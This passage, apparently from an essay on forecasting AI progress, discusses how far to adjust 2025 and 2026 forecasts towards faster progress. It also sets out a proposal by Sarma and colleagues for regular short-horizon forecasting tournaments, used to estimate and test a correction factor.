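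On this evidence, a 2025 forecast about a benchmark, a time horizon or an AI company's revenue should probably be adjusted substantially towards faster progress. A forecast from late 2026 needs a smaller adjustment, and forecasts about employment or household robots are best left unadjusted until more of them resolve. For the rapid scenario, this means raising the probability of the software and mathematics clauses without raising the probability of the whole scenario by the same factor, because the world could still fail to match its description of robots.

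Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Researchers could use those records to estimate the missing correction factor from one year's questions, then test it on the next year's to see whether it improves the forecasts or merely fits past surprises.
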